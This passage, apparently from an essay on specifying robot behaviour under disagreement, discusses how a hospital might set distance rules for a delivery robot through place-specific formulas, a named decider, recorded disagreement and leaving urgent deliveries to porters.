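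Varying the rule by place works well when the people who disagree spend most of their time in different places, because each group can have its own rule. The engineer could write G (on_ward_7 → ∀p (dist(p) > 1.5)) for a ward with frail patients and set a limit of half a metre in the service corridor. But someone still has to choose a rule for the main corridor, and a visitor who walks from one area to the other may not know what to expect from the robot.

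For the main corridor, the hospital could name a decider, such as its safety committee. A small body would then choose for everyone, as the engineer would have done, but openly and with reasons that people could challenge. The losers are more likely to accept the ruling if they agreed to the decider before they knew how it would rule. It also matters that the decider has the power to decide, unlike the representative whom the Security Council sent to the Middle East, who could only promote agreement.

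Recording the disagreement keeps the losing readings available. The engineer can have the verifier check the robot against each group's formula and publish which ones it satisfies, much as the Council's records preserve the Indian and Israeli readings side by side. She needs the formulas for this because Pfister and colleagues' scores, which they intend for choosing what to discuss first, would show no conflict between a patient and a nurse who both chose "healthy" but disagree about R. A record doesn't determine what the robot should do, so the hospital also has to add a temporary rule and a date for reviewing it, since without the date the rule may easily become permanent.

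A hospital can come closest to constructive ambiguity by leaving the disputed part unformalized. If only two of the robot's 40 daily deliveries are urgent, porters can carry those two, and the committee never has to vote on R. This is probably the best way to begin, because the trial can start and the patients can see how the robot behaves on ordinary deliveries before they judge the harder case. It becomes expensive if urgent deliveries are common or if no porter works at night.

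However, the engineer can't keep the question open by leaving out a rule about urgent medicine. Without one, the robot may pass at any distance, which satisfies the nurses but not the patients. Instead, she has to write a formula that bars the robot from carrying urgent medicine at all.
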